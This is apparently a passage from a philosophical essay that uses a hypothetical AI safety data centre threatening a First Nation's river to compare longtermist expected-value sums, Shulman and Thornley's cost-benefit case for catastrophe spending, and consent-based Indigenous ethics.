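A one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worth a billion lives on the main longtermist estimate, but only about one 36,000th of a life over 175 years, which is too little for any sensible regulator to give up a river. The shorter horizon therefore removes the argument from tiny probabilities. Leaving out digital minds and space settlement would have nearly the same effect, since even over a million years of ordinary life on Earth, the chance would be worth only a tenth of a life.

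A longtermist could adopt a shorter horizon without valuing later people any less. Wenzlhuemer cites Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who draw on chaos theory to argue that present conditions affect a complex system less and less as time passes. Someone who cares equally about every century may therefore do best to focus on the near-term effects she can estimate. Extinction is an exception because its effects do not fade.

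Sizeable risks remain worth reducing under the shorter horizon. It cuts the number of people in the calculation by a factor of about 36 trillion, but 2.8 million expected lives still justify a serious effort.

A shorter horizon doesn't protect the First Nation, however. If its population stays at 5,000, seven generations total 35,000 people. Even if the damage to the water killed all of them, which is far worse than the case supposes, the developer's gain would be 80 times as large as that loss. The loss would outweigh the gain only if the reduction in risk were smaller than about one in 800,000. With 10²⁴ future lives, the reduction would have to be smaller than about one in 3 × 10¹⁹. Under a shorter horizon, the developer must at least claim a reduction large enough for somebody to examine.

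The First Nation would also get some of the benefit. Its expected share over seven generations is:

10⁻⁴ × 35,000 = 3.5 lives

Other people would receive almost all of the 2.8 million, while the First Nation suffered all the damage to its water.

The figure of 28 billion comes from putting the number of years in Lyons's teaching into a longtermist calculation, which is not a Haudenosaunee method. Lyons wants chiefs to ask what land and water they will pass on to their descendants. He does not tell them to multiply a probability by a population, and doing so leaves out the kinship that gave the seventh generation its claim. The people in the example might also be Cree or Dene, and might not count seven generations at all. It would therefore be wrong to call 2.8 million the Indigenous estimate of what is at stake.

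### Why consent makes the difference

Consent and relational duty can protect the First Nation where the shorter time horizon cannot. If its members can refuse the project, the developer must find another site or offer terms they will accept. On a relational view, the developer owes them that choice because it would become their neighbour and use their water. The duty is the same whether the claimed benefit is almost nothing or 10²⁰ lives.

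The members might well agree to the project, since human extinction caused by AI would end their nation too. They could ask for a cooling system that takes no river water, an independent hydrologist, and the power to stop the pumps. The developer would have little reason to offer any of these if it could already proceed on the basis of a calculation.

Longtermists can accept a right to refuse because, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, their argument exempts actions that violate a serious moral constraint. But the First Nation could not rely on this exemption, because the constraint has to come from some other part of morality, and in the version of the argument that Mogensen rejects, it would count for little against 10²⁰ lives.

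People who are not Indigenous may also refuse to add up everyone's gains and losses. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views that reject or limit adding up benefits to different people. On one such view, a regulator would compare individuals in pairs. An outsider's chance of survival rises by one in 10,000, while a member of the First Nation certainly loses clean water. If the loss to each member is greater than the gain to any single outsider, the number of outsiders makes no difference. This gives the First Nation strong protection. But the table shows that the same small gain, given to everyone alive, amounts to 830,000 expected lives, which many people will find hard to disregard.

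The regulator should also ask whether the research could happen elsewhere. Suppose another site would harm nobody's water but cost $200 million more. That may seem to settle the matter in the First Nation's favour. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, however, the same money could have paid for further safety work:

Reduction in risk from $200 million: 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁶
Lives over 175 years: 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 28 billion = 56,000

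This number exceeds the 35,000 people in seven generations of the First Nation, so a calculation limited to lives could favour damaging the river just to save money. The calculation assumes that the developer would spend the savings on safety, which most companies probably wouldn't. But a company that credibly promised to do so would pass the test.

The same calculation could also count against the project. A data centre used for safety research may also train more powerful models. If those models raised the risk of extinction by 0.02 points while the research lowered it by 0.01, the project would result in a net loss of 10²⁰ expected lives. Longtermists would then strongly oppose it. Their position would protect the river, but for a reason unrelated to the people who depend on it.

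### The ordinary cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments do not need longtermism to justify much more spending on these dangers. They object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, but voters would not accept this for long.

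Their own argument starts from what people will pay to keep themselves safe. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, they combine a 10 per cent risk from AI with 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. This gives the average American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

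Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the US government could take, including vaccine research, better laboratory security, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for saving a life, $7 million, the benefit is:

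Reduction in each American's risk: 0.1 × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points
American lives saved: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500
Value before discounting: 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
Value after ten years' discounting at 7 per cent: about $646 billion

Americans already alive would receive about 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even if future generations did not matter.

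The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to picture a huge number of possible worlds that fit our evidence, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three. Evidence could still defeat their argument, because on these assumptions the cost would exceed the benefit if the measures lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. By contrast, Bostrom's figure for a tiny reduction in risk could be wrong by a factor of a trillion without changing his advice.

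Few of the longtermists' measures against catastrophe require taking a river or land from an Indigenous people. A government could, for example, fund vaccine research or persuade other countries to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Much of this work therefore need not bring longtermists into conflict with people who put consent first.

The invented data centre does create that conflict, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not resolve it in the First Nation's favour. If the case arose in the United States, a 0.01-point reduction would be worth at least a tenth of $646 billion, or about $65 billion, to Americans. Suppose again that the damage killed all 35,000 members of the seven generations. At $7 million each, the first 5,000 lives would come to $35 billion. Discounting at 7 per cent reduces the later generations so sharply that all seven together come to about $43 billion, still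 less than the developer's benefit. For one member of the seventh generation, 150 years from now, the value is:

At 7 per cent: $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁵⁰ ≈ $270
At 3 per cent: $7 million ÷ 1.03¹⁵⁰ ≈ $83,000

Longtermists and Haudenosaunee chiefs would both find these values absurd. Shulman and Thornley used the 7 per cent rate to make their own case harder to prove, and did not propose it for decisions about distant descendants. But they say it is the higher of the two rates that US regulators have told agencies to use.

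They would add to the standard method the amount that citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that mostly benefit the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could start to rebuild civilisation. Officials could also count what people would pay to leave the First Nation's water alone. That would make the analysis more humane, but officials would still weigh the First Nation's refusal as only one amount among many.

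Shulman and Thornley also want a policy that is "democratically acceptable", meaning one that a democratic government could adopt and maintain. This sensibly limits what longtermists may ask of voters, but it offers little protection to a people of 5,000, because the rest of a country of 330 million can easily accept a loss that falls on that group.

### Whether a duty to a place can meet a global danger

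People who live beside a river can decide together how to care for it, but an AI system that escapes control may threaten everyone. If consent matters when a company takes water, it should also matter when a company exposes people to a risk of death. A developer that raised the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would impose that risk on 8.3 billion people, few of whom had agreed to it. If every people had to consent, any one of thousands could veto the project. This would stop a reckless developer, but the same rule could let one people block a treaty that protected all the others.

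It is also unclear when the First Nation's refusal should be overridden. Suppose the research would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and no other site would do. It would then save an expected 830 million people alive today, and few would still say that 5,000 people may refuse. But if the duty to respect their refusal does not depend on how many lives are at stake, it is hard to explain why the refusal should be overridden here and not in the original case.

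A defender could reply that consent need not mean an absolute veto. Anaya treats a people's refusal as a presumption against a project, and an emergency can override a presumption. This is reasonable, but someone must then judge how serious the emergency has to be, and that judgement will probably involve counting lives.

Competing claims could be hard to rank here too, as they were over Australia's radioactive waste. Suppose a First Nation upstream wants the data centre for its income, while another downstream would lose its fishery. They have good reason to share the income and look for a design that spares the fish, but if they can't agree, relational accountability doesn't determine whose claim comes first.

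### Whether a global sum licenses sacrifice

The corresponding danger for longtermists is that officials may sacrifice people based on an estimate nobody can check. Even if the developer's figure is right, the research prevents extinction in only one of every 10,000 possible worlds. In the other 9,999, the First Nation loses its water and the research makes no difference to humanity's survival. Nobody could find out afterwards which kind of world they were in. The developer also supplies the estimate and profits if the regulator believes it.

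Wenzlhuemer gives examples of where such reasoning can lead. In his doctoral dissertation, Beckstead argued that saving lives in poor countries deserves less priority than saving lives in rich ones, because people in rich countries have more influence on the long-term future. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that protection against some technologies might require preventive policing and global surveillance. Neither proposed taking an Indigenous people's water, but a small nation with little money or influence would do badly under Beckstead's reasoning, even though each of its members counts equally in the basic sum.

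Milder forms of longtermism may not remove the problem. Elizabeth Hupfer considers people who combine a weak version with effective altruism, a movement that looks for causes that are important, neglected and open to progress. She argues that they will still give priority to the far future and neglect the people of the near future who most need help. Her argument is about scarce money, so it applies more easily to donors than to a regulator, who can protect a river without spending much.

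A longtermist can reply that a regulator should distrust a number from a company that stands to gain from it, and can ask independent researchers to check the claim. Another reply is that if companies could get water by stating a probability, they would all state one, and honest estimates would soon be hard to find. In a related argument about politics, Shulman and Thornley warn that people may fear that longtermists with too much power would impose burdens on the living, and may therefore shut them out of government. They advise longtermists to commit publicly to limits that other citizens can accept, which would win more cooperation and so reduce more risk.

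A promise never to override a people's consent would fit well with this advice. This may be the best reason a longtermist can give for respecting the First Nation's refusal without appealing to rights. But the reason depends on the consequences, so it would no longer apply if a company could take the water secretly without affecting public trust, even though the First Nation would lose just as much.

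Ignoring every unverifiable estimate would also be dangerous. There may never be a reliable test of whether safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 10,000. If it does, and a regulator rejects the research for lack of proof, the expected loss is 830,000 lives among people now alive. Those put at risk would include members of other First Nations who had no part in the decision.
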